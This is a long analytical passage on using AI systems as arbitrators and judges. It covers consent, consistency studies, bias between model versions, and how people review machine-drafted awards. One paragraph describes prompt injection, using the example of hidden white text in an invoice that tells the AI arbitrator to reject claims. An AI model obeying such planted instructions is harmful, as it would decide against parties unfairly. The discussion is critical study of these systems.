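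Eidenmueller and Varesis expect states to compete for AI arbitration, and they welcome it. They think common-law countries will have an advantage because their case law gives machine-learning systems more to learn from. Varesis adds that states should make fewer of their arbitration rules mandatory and publish awards in a form that software can use. Publishing awards has a drawback, since many parties choose arbitration to keep their affairs private. States would also compete mainly to attract whoever drafts the arbitration clause. Two companies with equal bargaining power may both gain from that, but a customer who has never read the clause has no way to favour a state that protects her.

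### Claims that nobody would otherwise hear

For a small claim, the alternative to a decision by a machine is often no decision at all. Briggs (2026), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, returns in his speech *AI and Civil Justice* to his 2016 review of the English civil courts. The review found that their main weakness was poor access for people with small and moderate claims. Lawyers cost too much relative to the sums claimed, and a losing claimant might have to pay the other side's lawyer as well. AI tools now let people draft a passable claim for free, and Briggs expects a "tsunami" of such claims. Judges take far longer to read a claim than AI takes to draft one, and he doubts that taxpayers will fund many more judges. He thinks the courts will have to use AI themselves, and that help with summaries and research will not raise their productivity nearly enough.

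A machine that gets some small disputes wrong may be worse than a careful judge but still better than no decision at all for a subcontractor who is owed $4,000 and cannot afford to claim it. Judges may also lack the time to be careful. Briggs cites a study which found that judges in Brazil, where the backlog is around 80 million cases, give an average of nine decisions per working day.

The AAA also presents its AI Arbitrator as a way to widen access. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reports savings of about 35% to 45% in cost and 20% to 25% in time, compared with traditional documents-only construction arbitrations. These figures come from early testing by the AAA, which sells the service. The article does not give the number of cases tested or specify whether the costs include the parties' legal fees.

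If the saving is in the AAA's charges alone, the $2,500 price implies that an ordinary documents-only case costs roughly $3,800 to $4,500. According to the National Law Review, the service accepted claims of up to $25,000 in May 2026. For a claim of that size, the cost would then fall from 15–18% of the sum in dispute to 10%. For a $4,000 claim, the fee would still be more than 60% of the sum. A procedure with a paid human reviewer therefore does little for the smallest claims, and someone whose main concern is access has a reason to remove the reviewer.

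Cheap decisions also help businesses that claim against individuals. A debt buyer with 50,000 small accounts would gain more from a $20 procedure than a consumer claiming for one broken kettle. Whether that improves access to justice depends on how many debts are genuine and how many debtors manage to respond.

### Letting the dispute set the limit

Briggs leaves it to the public to decide whether robots should replace judges, which he calls a democratic question. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a judge if the case threatened someone's liberty, home, access to their children or solvency. He expects the threshold to be hard to define and thinks it may well move. His guess draws on discussions during his review ten years earlier, so it is weak evidence of what the public thinks now.

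*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, a 2026 article in the Journal of International Arbitration, proposes two tracks for arbitration. On the first, human arbitrators find the facts, do the legal reasoning and sign the award, but may use AI for document handling, translation, retrieval and drafting. They must disclose this use, and both sides must have the same access to the tools. On the second, a certified AI system decides the merits, and a person checks only legality and due process. The article recommends this AI-only track solely for pilots in highly structured, low-value, high-volume disputes where the parties have explicitly consented. Decisions on this track would be close to autonomous AI decisions, because no person adopts the system's view of the merits as their own.

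During a pilot, the operators would freeze the configuration, so that the same model with the same settings decided every case. Otherwise, two identical claims filed a week apart could go to different systems, and an expert could not rerun a disputed case under the original conditions. The system would also log its steps. The article proposes a dossier to help a court decide whether to enforce the result. It would contain the tools and versions used, digital fingerprints of the files, sealed logs, reports of irregularities and a statement of how far anyone can explain the output.

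These records show whether someone has altered a logged step. The article stresses that they do not guarantee that the log is complete or the decision correct. It lists prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions aimed at the model, as one threat. Suppose the general contractor hides a line of white text in an invoice, telling the system to reject any claim without a written order. The fingerprint will still match, because that is the file the contractor submitted.

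English courts already let a formula set the instalments for some debts. Their online service for money claims opened to the public in March 2018 and then took claims of up to £10,000, according to *Practice Direction Update 111*. Suppose a man admits that he owes £2,400 and offers £50 a month, but his creditor wants £200. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51R*, if neither has a lawyer, the court's computer applies a published formula to the information they submitted and works out what he can probably afford, say £110 a month. If the creditor accepts that figure and asks for judgment, the court must enter judgment on those terms. Either party then has 19 days from the judgment to object, with reasons, and have a judge reconsider the instalments.

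*Future Visions of Justice* (Birss, 2024), a speech by the deputy head of civil justice, explains that having a computer do the calculation took no discretion away from anyone, because court staff had already been applying a formula from a sheet of paper and could not depart from it. Different parts of the system were accidentally using two slightly different formulae. To program the calculation, the rule-makers had to choose one, and they published it with the rule. A judge who reconsiders the result can set different terms. As far as Birss knew, the change had caused no difficulty and attracted very little comment.

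This precedent supports the graded view, but only for a very simple kind of decision. The debtor has already admitted the debt, so the formula does not have to establish liability or weigh evidence. Birss calls the formula much less complex than a language model, and he cannot imagine a legal system without people as key decision-makers. The court's rules also imposed the formula without the debtor's agreement, though the debtor can ask for a judge. A party to an arbitration is usually protected instead by its consent at the start, and has very little recourse afterwards.

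Six features of a dispute do most of the work in the graded view.

| Feature | Favours a machine | Favours a person |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The loser can absorb the loss | The case threatens a home, a livelihood or a business |
| Credibility | Documents settle the facts | Witnesses contradict each other |
| Novelty of the law | The rule is settled and familiar | The case raises an open legal question |
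| Reversibility | Someone can reopen the decision and the winner can repay | The decision is final or its effects are permanent |
| Equality of the parties | Both have advice and the same technology | One wrote the clause and uses the system every week |
| Access to a human afterwards | Either side can have a person reconsider everything | The loser has only a narrow challenge in court |

Schemes tend to measure the stakes of a dispute by the sum claimed, which is a poor measure. A $4,000 invoice means little to a large contractor but may be a month's income for a sole trader. Confining machines to low-value, high-volume disputes also makes Meliniotis's worry about a shared bias more pressing. A system that undervalued each of 20,000 claims by $200 would shift $4 million from claimants to respondents, and no claimant would have lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

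How easily a decision can be reversed depends partly on how the winner gets paid. Lehmann notes in *The New York Convention's Borderline* that new technologies may make decisions self-enforcing, for instance through a smart contract, a program that can transfer money automatically when a set condition is met. A loser who could otherwise have withheld payment and argued in court would then have to sue to get the money back.

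Somebody also has to sort the disputes, and the feature that determines where a dispute belongs may emerge only from the evidence. The drywall claim looks suitable for a machine as long as everyone believes that the site manager gave his approval by email. If the email is ambiguous and the subcontractor says the manager also told him to "go ahead" on the phone, the case depends on whom to believe. A graded scheme therefore needs a way to transfer a case to a person partway through. The parties should be able to trigger the transfer themselves, because a system that misses the ambiguity will not report it.

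### How good the consent has to be

The American Arbitration Association's *Should AI Be Unleashed or Restrained in Arbitration?* reports that panellists in a debate at its 2025 New York conference thought AI arbitrator models were suitable for lower-value, documents-only disputes in which the parties opt in. One of them, the lawyer Sarah Reynolds, said that the parties must choose to assume the risks and that an arbitrator should never assume those risks for them.

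Consent carries the most weight when the parties give it after the dispute has arisen. Two builders who disagree about an invoice know the sum and have seen the papers. They can tell whether anything depends on a witness, and they can compare the machine with an ordinary arbitration. If both choose the machine, it is hard for anyone else to object on their behalf. The AI Arbitrator relies on this kind of consent. But a party who owes money has little reason to agree to a faster decision. A service that depends on consent after the dispute may therefore get few cases, which gives its operator a reason to seek consent earlier, in the contract.

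A clause in a phone contract or a job offer is much weaker evidence of what the customer or employee wants. The company wrote the clause, the other side probably hasn't read it and couldn't have changed it, and nobody yet knows what the dispute will be about. Al Fatayri reports the legal scholar Horton's warning that where arbitration is mandatory, the fairness of apparent consent to an AI arbitrator may be questionable. Broyde and Mei expect courts to enforce AI clauses as written, and they cite *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion*, a 2011 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld a clause that barred class actions. The decision is good evidence of what American courts will enforce. But the Concepcions were phone customers disputing about $30 in sales tax, so their case is a poor example of parties designing their own procedure.

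The company would also face the same system repeatedly. A company with hundreds of similar cases could use a tool like the AAA's Resolution Simulator to learn which wording works best, while a customer with a single dispute would have little chance to do so. The simulator uses the AI Arbitrator's logic and so far covers only construction disputes. Sarah Chojecki of ArbTech raised the general problem when she asked the AAA's panel what happens if one party has access to all the technology and the other does not.

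Two large companies can agree to such a clause on more equal terms, but the system may change before they need it. If they sign in 2026 and first have a dispute in 2030, the operator will probably have replaced the model several times by then. Freezing the configuration during a pilot does not solve this. Parties also often agree to accept a human arbitrator whom an institution will choose years later, but they can look that person up and object before the arbitrator starts. An equivalent right to refuse the current version of a machine once a dispute exists would turn the clause back into an opt-in.

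For consent to be informed, a party would need answers to at least these questions:

- Which steps does the system perform, and does a person review the merits or only the procedure?
- Which version will decide, who trained it and on what material, and does its operator earn money from the other side?
- How often does it err, or differ from human arbitrators, in similar disputes, and how often do reviewers change its drafts?
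- What does the party give up, such as a hearing, reasons or an appeal, and what would a human decision cost?

The dossier proposed in *The Algorithmic Arbitrator* would identify the AI system's version and state the limits on explaining the system's output. Error rates would have to come from the operator or an independent tester. A fair objection is that parties appoint human arbitrators without such numbers, though they can ask colleagues about an arbitrator's reputation.

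Meliniotis would much more readily accept a settlement that the parties sign after considering a machine's answer to their dispute, and he thinks a court should enforce it like any other settlement. He objects to a promise, made in advance, to accept whatever the machine decides. Reading the result first protects both sides, but it leaves the winner with nothing if the loser refuses to sign. Parties to ordinary arbitration also promise in advance to accept the decision, for exactly that reason, so the advance promise cannot itself be the problem. His objection must be that the promise commits the parties to a decision for which no person can answer, and someone who rejects his view of authorship has no reason to accept that objection.

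### Whether the loser would accept the result

If losing parties regard a machine as unfair, they may challenge more awards or refuse to pay, which could make a cheap procedure expensive. Tyler's research on whether losers feel heard gives some reason to expect this.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which ordinary people judged the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They generally thought the human proceedings fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. In some circumstances, people thought the AI proceedings no less fair than the human ones. Their preference for human judges seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts that an AI judge had understood the litigant's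 perspective.

If that is right, part of the resistance could fade as people come to trust the systems' accuracy. The result is less encouraging for documents-only procedures, which save money by leaving out the hearing. The participants were also judging imaginary cases in which they had not lost any money themselves, and they did so before ChatGPT made such systems familiar.

Arbitration practitioners are cautious as well. Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case found in their 2025 survey of international arbitration that respondents broadly accepted arbitrators using AI for administrative and procedural tasks, but strongly resisted its use for tasks that require judgement. Al Fatayri surveyed 29 practitioners, recruited through professional networks, conferences and arbitration bodies, who also thought AI was better suited to complementing arbitrators than to replacing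 them. That sample is small, and its members have a professional interest in the answer. Neither survey measured how parties react after losing a case decided by a machine.

How losing parties behave would be better evidence than survey answers. An institution could compare how many of them pay an AI-drafted award without a court order with how many pay similar awards that people wrote alone. The English courts could count how many debtors ask a judge to reconsider their instalments. Birss's remark that the formula has attracted very little comment is mildly encouraging, but some debtors may be silent because they do not know they can ask for a judge.

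## How well and how evenly machines decide disputes

Two competent arbitrators could read the same contract and emails and award a subcontractor different sums without either making a demonstrable mistake. An AI arbitrator therefore has no single error rate that a careful party could check before agreeing to use it, though researchers measure parts of what such a rate would cover.

### What counts as deciding well

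There are five things a tester can check without an answer key:

- Does the system agree with people? The tester submits disputes that people have already decided and counts the matching outcomes. This treats the human decision as right, which the losing party may well deny.
- Does it give the same answer when someone submits the same dispute again?
- Does it use the law correctly? Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* describes accuracy in a judge as identifying the right rules and finding the facts that trigger them. This is easy to check for a filing deadline and hard for a question like waiver.
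- Does it ignore irrelevant facts? Changing the subcontractor's name should change nothing.
- Does it respond to relevant ones? Without exhibit 31, the site manager's "go ahead", the subcontractor should probably lose.

No single check is enough to show that a machine decides disputes well and evenly. A program that dismissed every claim would be perfectly consistent, and names would not affect its decisions. Where claimants usually lose, its decisions would also match people's most of the time.

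The list leaves out good writing because a ruling can read well and still be poorly reasoned. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers gave language models the qualifying exam for the Polish body that hears appeals over public contracts. The examiners found that the best models' rulings, notably those of GPT-4.1, could look professionally drafted to a non-expert. Across all the models, factual correctness averaged 72% and legal reasoning scored below 40%. Newer models would probably score higher, since *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) notes that rankings on LegalBench, a large set of legal tasks, mostly follow the models' general ability. But the gap between how rulings look and how sound they are weakens Volokh's proposal to judge a machine by how persuasive its opinions are. The crudest example of that gap is invented authorities, which have already caused one party to lose its award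 in Québec.

### Following the law and ignoring sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes prosecution that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. On a strict view of law, precedent should matter and sympathy should not. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy, much as students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, without success.

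GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the two researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-5 in a follow-up called *Silicon Formalism*, using a hypothetical car accident and asking which state's law applied. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French report on the study, the experiment varied where the accident happened, which party seemed more sympathetic, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a flexible standard. Wyoming's fixed rule selects the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota's flexible standard selects the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, which the designers of the original experiment took to be the state where both parties lived.

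Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that the 61 federal judges in the original experiment reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 did so every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92%, OpenAI's o4-mini 79% and GPT-4.1 50%. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 about four months apart, so a study of older models is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

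The judges' 52% understates how well they did. A standard leaves room for discretion, so some of the answers researchers marked wrong may have come from judges who deliberately avoided a result that seemed unjust. Others were plain mistakes. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that judges in the choice-of-law experiment occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. He still doubts that the machine's record makes it the better judge. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

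In arbitration, two companies that spent months negotiating a contract may want it applied as written. Using a machine is more worrying when the contract requires judgement. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of the law firm Reed Smith, writing in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, ask whether anyone can train a model to be "fair and reasonable" as many construction contracts use the phrase. They point out that parties who wanted a formula would tend not to choose those words.

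Models that ignored sympathy in two test cases may still be swayed by other irrelevant facts. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports tests of five models from 2025, including two versions of GPT-5, for two human biases. The halo effect is the tendency to let a person's prestige colour how we judge them, and the virtuous victim effect is the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. The researchers found that the models were modestly fairer than people but showed an elevated virtuous victim effect, and that results differed considerably between models and between runs.

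Arguments are a harder case, because a tribunal is supposed to respond to them. Smiley and Rogers expect lawyers to start writing submissions to persuade AI models, and to test drafts on "shadow" models that imitate the AI Arbitrator. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to study this, in which one model writes arguments for a party and another reads them and decides the case. If the decision changes, the tester still has to work out whether the arguments were stronger or just better worded.

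### The same question asked twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ran the best-known test of consistency, reported in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, on models that are now outdated. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which the judges had split two to one. They had a model change the names and condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side. Then they asked each of three models every question 20 times, with the settings as close to deterministic as the developers allowed. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

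A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had ruled for opposite parties, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the interests differently. This makes the instability a weaker sign of incompetence, but a party can still lose because of it.

Newer figures look better but are not comparable with the earlier ones. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked each of five models to resolve 259 disputes three times. Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave the same answer all three times in about 96% of disputes, and DeepSeek V3.1 in about 88%. The questions were different from the earlier ones, and three runs catch far less instability than 20. If a model gives the minority answer 5% of the time, 20 runs will expose the inconsistency about 64% of the time and three runs about 14%.

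An operator can make results more repeatable by running the system several times and taking the majority answer, as Wen and colleagues did. Suppose a model would rule for the subcontractor in 14 runs out of 20. A single run would favor the subcontractor 70% of the time, and a majority of three runs would do so about 78% of the time. More runs make the result more repeatable, but the case is still just as close. Showing the arbitrator the 14–6 split would be more useful, because she could see which cases need more of her time. Unlike a human tribunal, a system can also be rerun in private, so whoever runs it may be tempted to keep the answer they prefer, and can do so unless the system logs every run.

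Posner would rather keep the machine out of close calls. In his lecture, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

### How steady people are

Human judges may not decide cases by flipping a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge who lost his post for settling a hard custody question that way. Judges are not penalized when chance affects their decisions in less visible ways. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* describes an experiment in which rolling rigged dice shifted the sentences that people proposed for identical facts. Wills points to recent work in which the order of the evidence influenced even judges.

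The best-known finding of this kind, from a 2011 study of parole hearings, is that favourable rulings became steadily rarer during a session and recovered after the judges' meal breaks. *Generative Gap Filling* notes that critics responded the same year, arguing that much of the pattern came from the order in which the cases were heard, which was not random. People who cite the study as proof that a machine must be fairer are relying on a disputed result.

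The split appeals give a better sense of the human standard. In each of the 500 cases, one of three experienced judges disagreed with the other two, so a judge picked at random from the panel would agree with the outcome two times in three simply because of how the researchers chose the cases. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. Those rates are poor, but the models had only a summary of about 665 words, while the judges had full briefs and the record. The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, much more than with the courts. The summaries may have slanted the questions towards one answer, or similar training may have given the models similar tendencies, which would matter a great deal on a tribunal with several AI members.

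A fair comparison would give the same complete files to several arbitrators and to several runs of a current model, then compare how much the decisions vary within each group. *Silicon Formalism* comes closest because it gave judges and machines the same question. The best machines were much more consistent than the judges, but the question was a short one on a point of law with agreed facts. An arbitrator in a building dispute spends much of her effort on facts the parties contest.

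### Matching human decisions

Wen and colleagues took their disputes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. When users disagree about what happened, holders of UMA, a digital token, vote on the answer, and those with more tokens at stake have more votes. The researchers told the models to search only for information available before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final result in 89.6% of the disputes, Qwen Max in 89.2%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 88.0%, and the older GPT-4o in 78.4%.

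These disputes resemble expert determination, since each concerns a defined question. In one market, with over $200 million in trades, traders bet on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The token holders decided that this was not a suit, and many traders thought the vote unfair. If those traders were right, a model that matched the vote was scored as correct for repeating a bad decision. It is also unclear from the study how many of the 259 answers were "No", so it is hard to tell how impressive 90% is.

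The 2026 Kleros test used newer models and disputes much closer to consumer arbitration. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some customer complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges to Kleros, a company whose randomly selected, crowdsourced jurors decide them. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean gave 99 of these cases to language models and reported the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. Every model used the same instruction files and process, and applied the human jurors' decision rules.

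| Model | Consumer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Ast and his co-authors say that Opus 4.7 came closer than ChatGPT to the human jurors' results, but they don't give the jurors' own tally. All three models ruled for the company in the great majority of cases, although a customer who could choose would still want Opus 4.7. Ast and his co-authors therefore overstate the difference when they describe the models as having opposite leanings.

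The two versions of Claude agreed in 88 of the 99 cases (88.9%), but a program that always ruled for Lemon would have agreed with Opus 4.7 in 85. In ten of the 11 cases where the versions differed, Opus 4.7 ruled for the consumer and its successor ruled for the company. The reverse happened in the other case. Of the 14 consumers who won under Opus 4.7, only four would still have won under its successor.

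Some of this could be random variation between runs, since the article does not report repeated runs of the same version. But random variation should push cases in both directions, and if both were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about once in 85 tries.

The models' written reasons also suggest why their rulings differed. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and Opus 4.8 placed it more strictly on the person making the claim. That person had to prove the case from the documents submitted, and Opus 4.8 read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. In one dispute, a customer challenged a charge of roughly $60 from an online payment processor. The charge had appeared on a Lemon card that nobody had used since 2022, and Lemon produced no authentication records linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7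 treated this as strong initial evidence of fraud, which Lemon had failed to answer, and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also found Lemon's defence weak but ruled for Lemon because the customer still had to prove his own case. It reasoned that the processor was legitimate, which pointed more to a data breach at a third party than to a proven failure by Lemon.

Both versions' reasoning would look respectable in an award. The newer one applied its theory more consistently, and that strictness also explains the one case where the decision shifted in a consumer's favour. But Lemon, if anyone, would hold the authentication records, and a customer can hardly document a purchase he never made. An arbitrator could sensibly have required Lemon to produce the records or lose the case. The instructions apparently allowed either approach, and the choice between them decided the case. The rules for such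 a scheme could remove at least some of that latitude by stating who must prove what.

All three authors belong to Kleros, Ast as founder and chief executive, George as director of research and Dean as a member of the supervisory board. Kleros sells dispute resolution by panels, and the article's recommendation to use panels of several models suits that business. The test also covers only a single company's disputes. The authors have published the data, though, so anyone can check the counts.

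### Choosing the model as one chooses an arbitrator

Lawyers in commercial arbitration select arbitrators carefully, reading past awards and asking colleagues about reputations, because different people can reach different results on the same facts. The Kleros paper argues that models now need the same scrutiny. If the rates in its test held across 10,000 small disputes, about 900 more customers would lose under Opus 4.8 than under Opus 4.7.

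A company with records of old disputes can run them through every available model in an afternoon and specify the most favourable model in its standard terms. The model's name and version number would mean nothing to most customers.

Differences between models can be much larger than in the Kleros test. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether a party should break a contract when a better offer came along and damages could fully compensate the other side. With the basic prompt, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. All the models correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001, but they differed over whether a profitable breach was acceptable.

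When told to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. Whoever writes the prompt therefore has some of the same power over the result as whoever picks the model. A gap of 96 points on identical facts is hard to dismiss, even though these are 2025 models giving advice rather than ruling on claims, and Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal technology.

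Rizner suggests that parties who expect AI to take part in a decision should name a "model of record" in advance. This stops either side from looking for a favorable model once a dispute arises, but it does little for a customer whose supplier chose the model. The developer may also withdraw the named model before a dispute arises, and if the clause names only a product family, the parties get whatever model that name refers to later. Neither Lemon nor its customers had to agree to a stricter burden of proof for the Kleros results to change. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) makes the related objection that private interests shape the models judges would rely on.

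The Kleros paper proposes borrowing remedies that arbitration already has: lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version used in each case, and a right to challenge a model whose known leanings raise a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. Its experiment also suggests that, before replacing a model, an institution could run the old and new versions on a fixed set of past disputes and publish which results changed and in whose favour. In the experiment, 99 cases were enough to reveal a change that the overall agreement rate of 88.9% would have hidden.

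### Learning from past awards

An institution can also shape a model by training it on earlier decisions, as the AAA did with its 1,500 construction awards. The model learns which outcomes tend to follow which facts. If past arbitrators usually denied payment for extra work without a written order, the model will tend to deny it too. This makes decisions more consistent, because two subcontractors with the same emails and the same missing signature start from similar drafts even if different arbitrators review them. Parties who can predict the result may also settle sooner.

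The same process preserves the flaws in the old awards. Er warns in Mealey's International Arbitration Report that such a collection contains past arbitrators' biases, and that a system trained on it may entrench them or suppress new legal arguments. Suppose the drywall subcontractor argues that a message in a site-management app counts as a written change order. If the awards come mostly from projects run on paper, the training material will contain little to support her, even if her argument is good.

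An award is also an incomplete record of a dispute. It contains the arbitrator's account of the evidence, so an email she overlooked will probably not appear in it, and a system that learns from the award cannot learn that she missed something. Posner similarly says that models trained on court opinions learn what he calls the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish, and have no access to the motives and pressures behind them.

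If such a system scored well against other past awards, it could have learned either to decide well or to repeat the mistakes in the awards it was trained on. A better test would have experienced arbitrators decide new cases without seeing the system's drafts, then compare their decisions with the drafts and with one another. If the system differed from the arbitrators no more than they differed among themselves, the general contractor would have little reason to complain about inconsistency. If its differences ran mostly in one direction, say against small subcontractors, the arbitrators could reread those files to look for the reason. The AAA has the case files and the arbitrators to run this test. It could also count the changes its arbitrators make to the system's drafts, although a low count could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is checking them closely.

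## Whether a person who reviews a machine's draft controls the result

Professional guidelines let a machine do much of an arbitrator's work on the assumption that the arbitrator who signs will catch its mistakes. Her control over the result depends on how often she would notice that something needed changing, and her signature does not show this.

### How an arbitrator can lose control and keep her authority

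An arbitrator can easily check what a machine's summary contains. If a summary of the drywall file states that clause 12 required written change orders, she can read clause 12 to confirm it. But if the summary leaves out exhibit 31, nothing in it would lead her to that exhibit.

The sum proposed in a draft award can also influence the arbitrator who reviews it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer seen, even when there is good reason to disregard it. *Inside the Arbitrator's Mind* reports experiments in which arbitrators, like judges, were prone to anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* describes similar findings from a study of 167 federal magistrate judges, and a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. Martin's *The First Draft Trap* (2026) calls an AI draft "the most seductive anchor imaginable" because it looks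 like something a lawyer would write. That is plausible, since a draft award gives reasons for its figure, unlike an irrelevant number. But Martin was writing for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI. The experiments on judges and arbitrators also did not use machine-written awards, so they don't show how strong the effect of one would be.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It differs from anchoring, which can keep an arbitrator too close to the draft even after reading the whole file. Good drafts encourage automation bias, because after forty that held up, reading the next one closely feels like a waste of time. The threat of punishment does not reliably prevent it. Courts have been sanctioning people for unchecked AI citations for years, yet *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the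 author of court filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

A system's stated confidence is a poor guide to which drafts an arbitrator can skim to save time. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, tested chatbots on Indian contract law and measured how often they gave a wrong verdict while stating a confidence of at least nine out of ten. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT.

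Thorough checking can take more time than the tool saves. If the drywall file runs to 300 pages and the arbitrator needs two minutes a page, reading it takes ten hours. Reading a draft award takes perhaps another half hour. If she reads both, she spends more time reading than she would have without the machine, though she may still save time on the writing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues more generally that in high-consequence work, the cost of monitoring an AI system may make it cheaper to give the task to a person. Disagreeing with a draft is also more work than agreeing with it, because the arbitrator has to write new reasons instead of just signing.

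A reviewer who misses an error in a machine's draft still gets the blame. PYMNTS reports that two American judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors. The judges were responsible for those orders, whoever had drafted them. In arbitration, the institution may have chosen the system, its training material and the time allowed for review, but the award carries the arbitrator's name. If the institution can blame a careless reviewer, it has less reason to fix the tool.

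### Experiments on human review

The experiment closest to reviewing a machine's draft comes from debt collection. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff check whether companies that buy unpaid debts have met the legal requirements for a judgment against people who never responded to the lawsuit. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court's research attorneys have an average of four minutes per case, and that a file averages about 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum.

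They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. For each of seven requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passage it relied on, with a link to the page. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant, and had each review 12 cases for up to ten minutes each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and 25.9% faster. Eighteen of the reviews involved a creditor who had asked for more than its complaint allowed. Assisted students caught the discrepancy in 94% of them and unassisted students in 61%.

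Review helped here, but most of the improvement came from the machine. Averaged over the seven requirements, the students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and the two together about 94%. Worledge and colleagues did not find the reviewers' gain of roughly one point over the assistant alone statistically significant.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but the combined score was only a point higher than the assistant's alone, so they must also have wrongly overruled it in about 3% of the judgements where it was right. There was also some automation bias, since students who had never seen the assistant's advice tended to do better on the requirements it got wrong than students who had.

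The assistant was also unusually easy to check. Lawyers had fixed the list of requirements beforehand, so a missing document showed up as an unmet requirement. An arbitrator in the drywall case has no such list and has to notice that the general contractor may have waived the clause. The assistant's links to the evidence also helped. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations they could check against evidence reduced that reliance. They also describe an experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time for a task by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

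Evidence from real courts is more reassuring about whether people passively accept a machine's output, though it concerns scores, not drafts. Many American courts give judges a score that predicts whether an arrested person will miss a hearing or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research, including the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases. In that trial, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Other studies also found that judges often overrode the scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest that judges rely too heavily on them.

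A score is easier to ignore than a draft award. The judge still makes the decision and gives the reasons herself, so disagreeing with the score takes no extra work. The 70% figure also doesn't measure the score's influence, because judges would have reached many of the same decisions without it.

It is also unclear whether reliance grows with use, as Meliniotis predicts it will among arbitrators who edit machine drafts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who becomes more responsive to algorithmic advice as she sees it in a larger share of her cases. If that is right, a small pilot will understate how much people would rely on a tool in wider use. But one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review found that the effect of a sentencing tool in Virginia shrank over time. Neither the model nor the study concerns drafts written in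 fluent legal prose.

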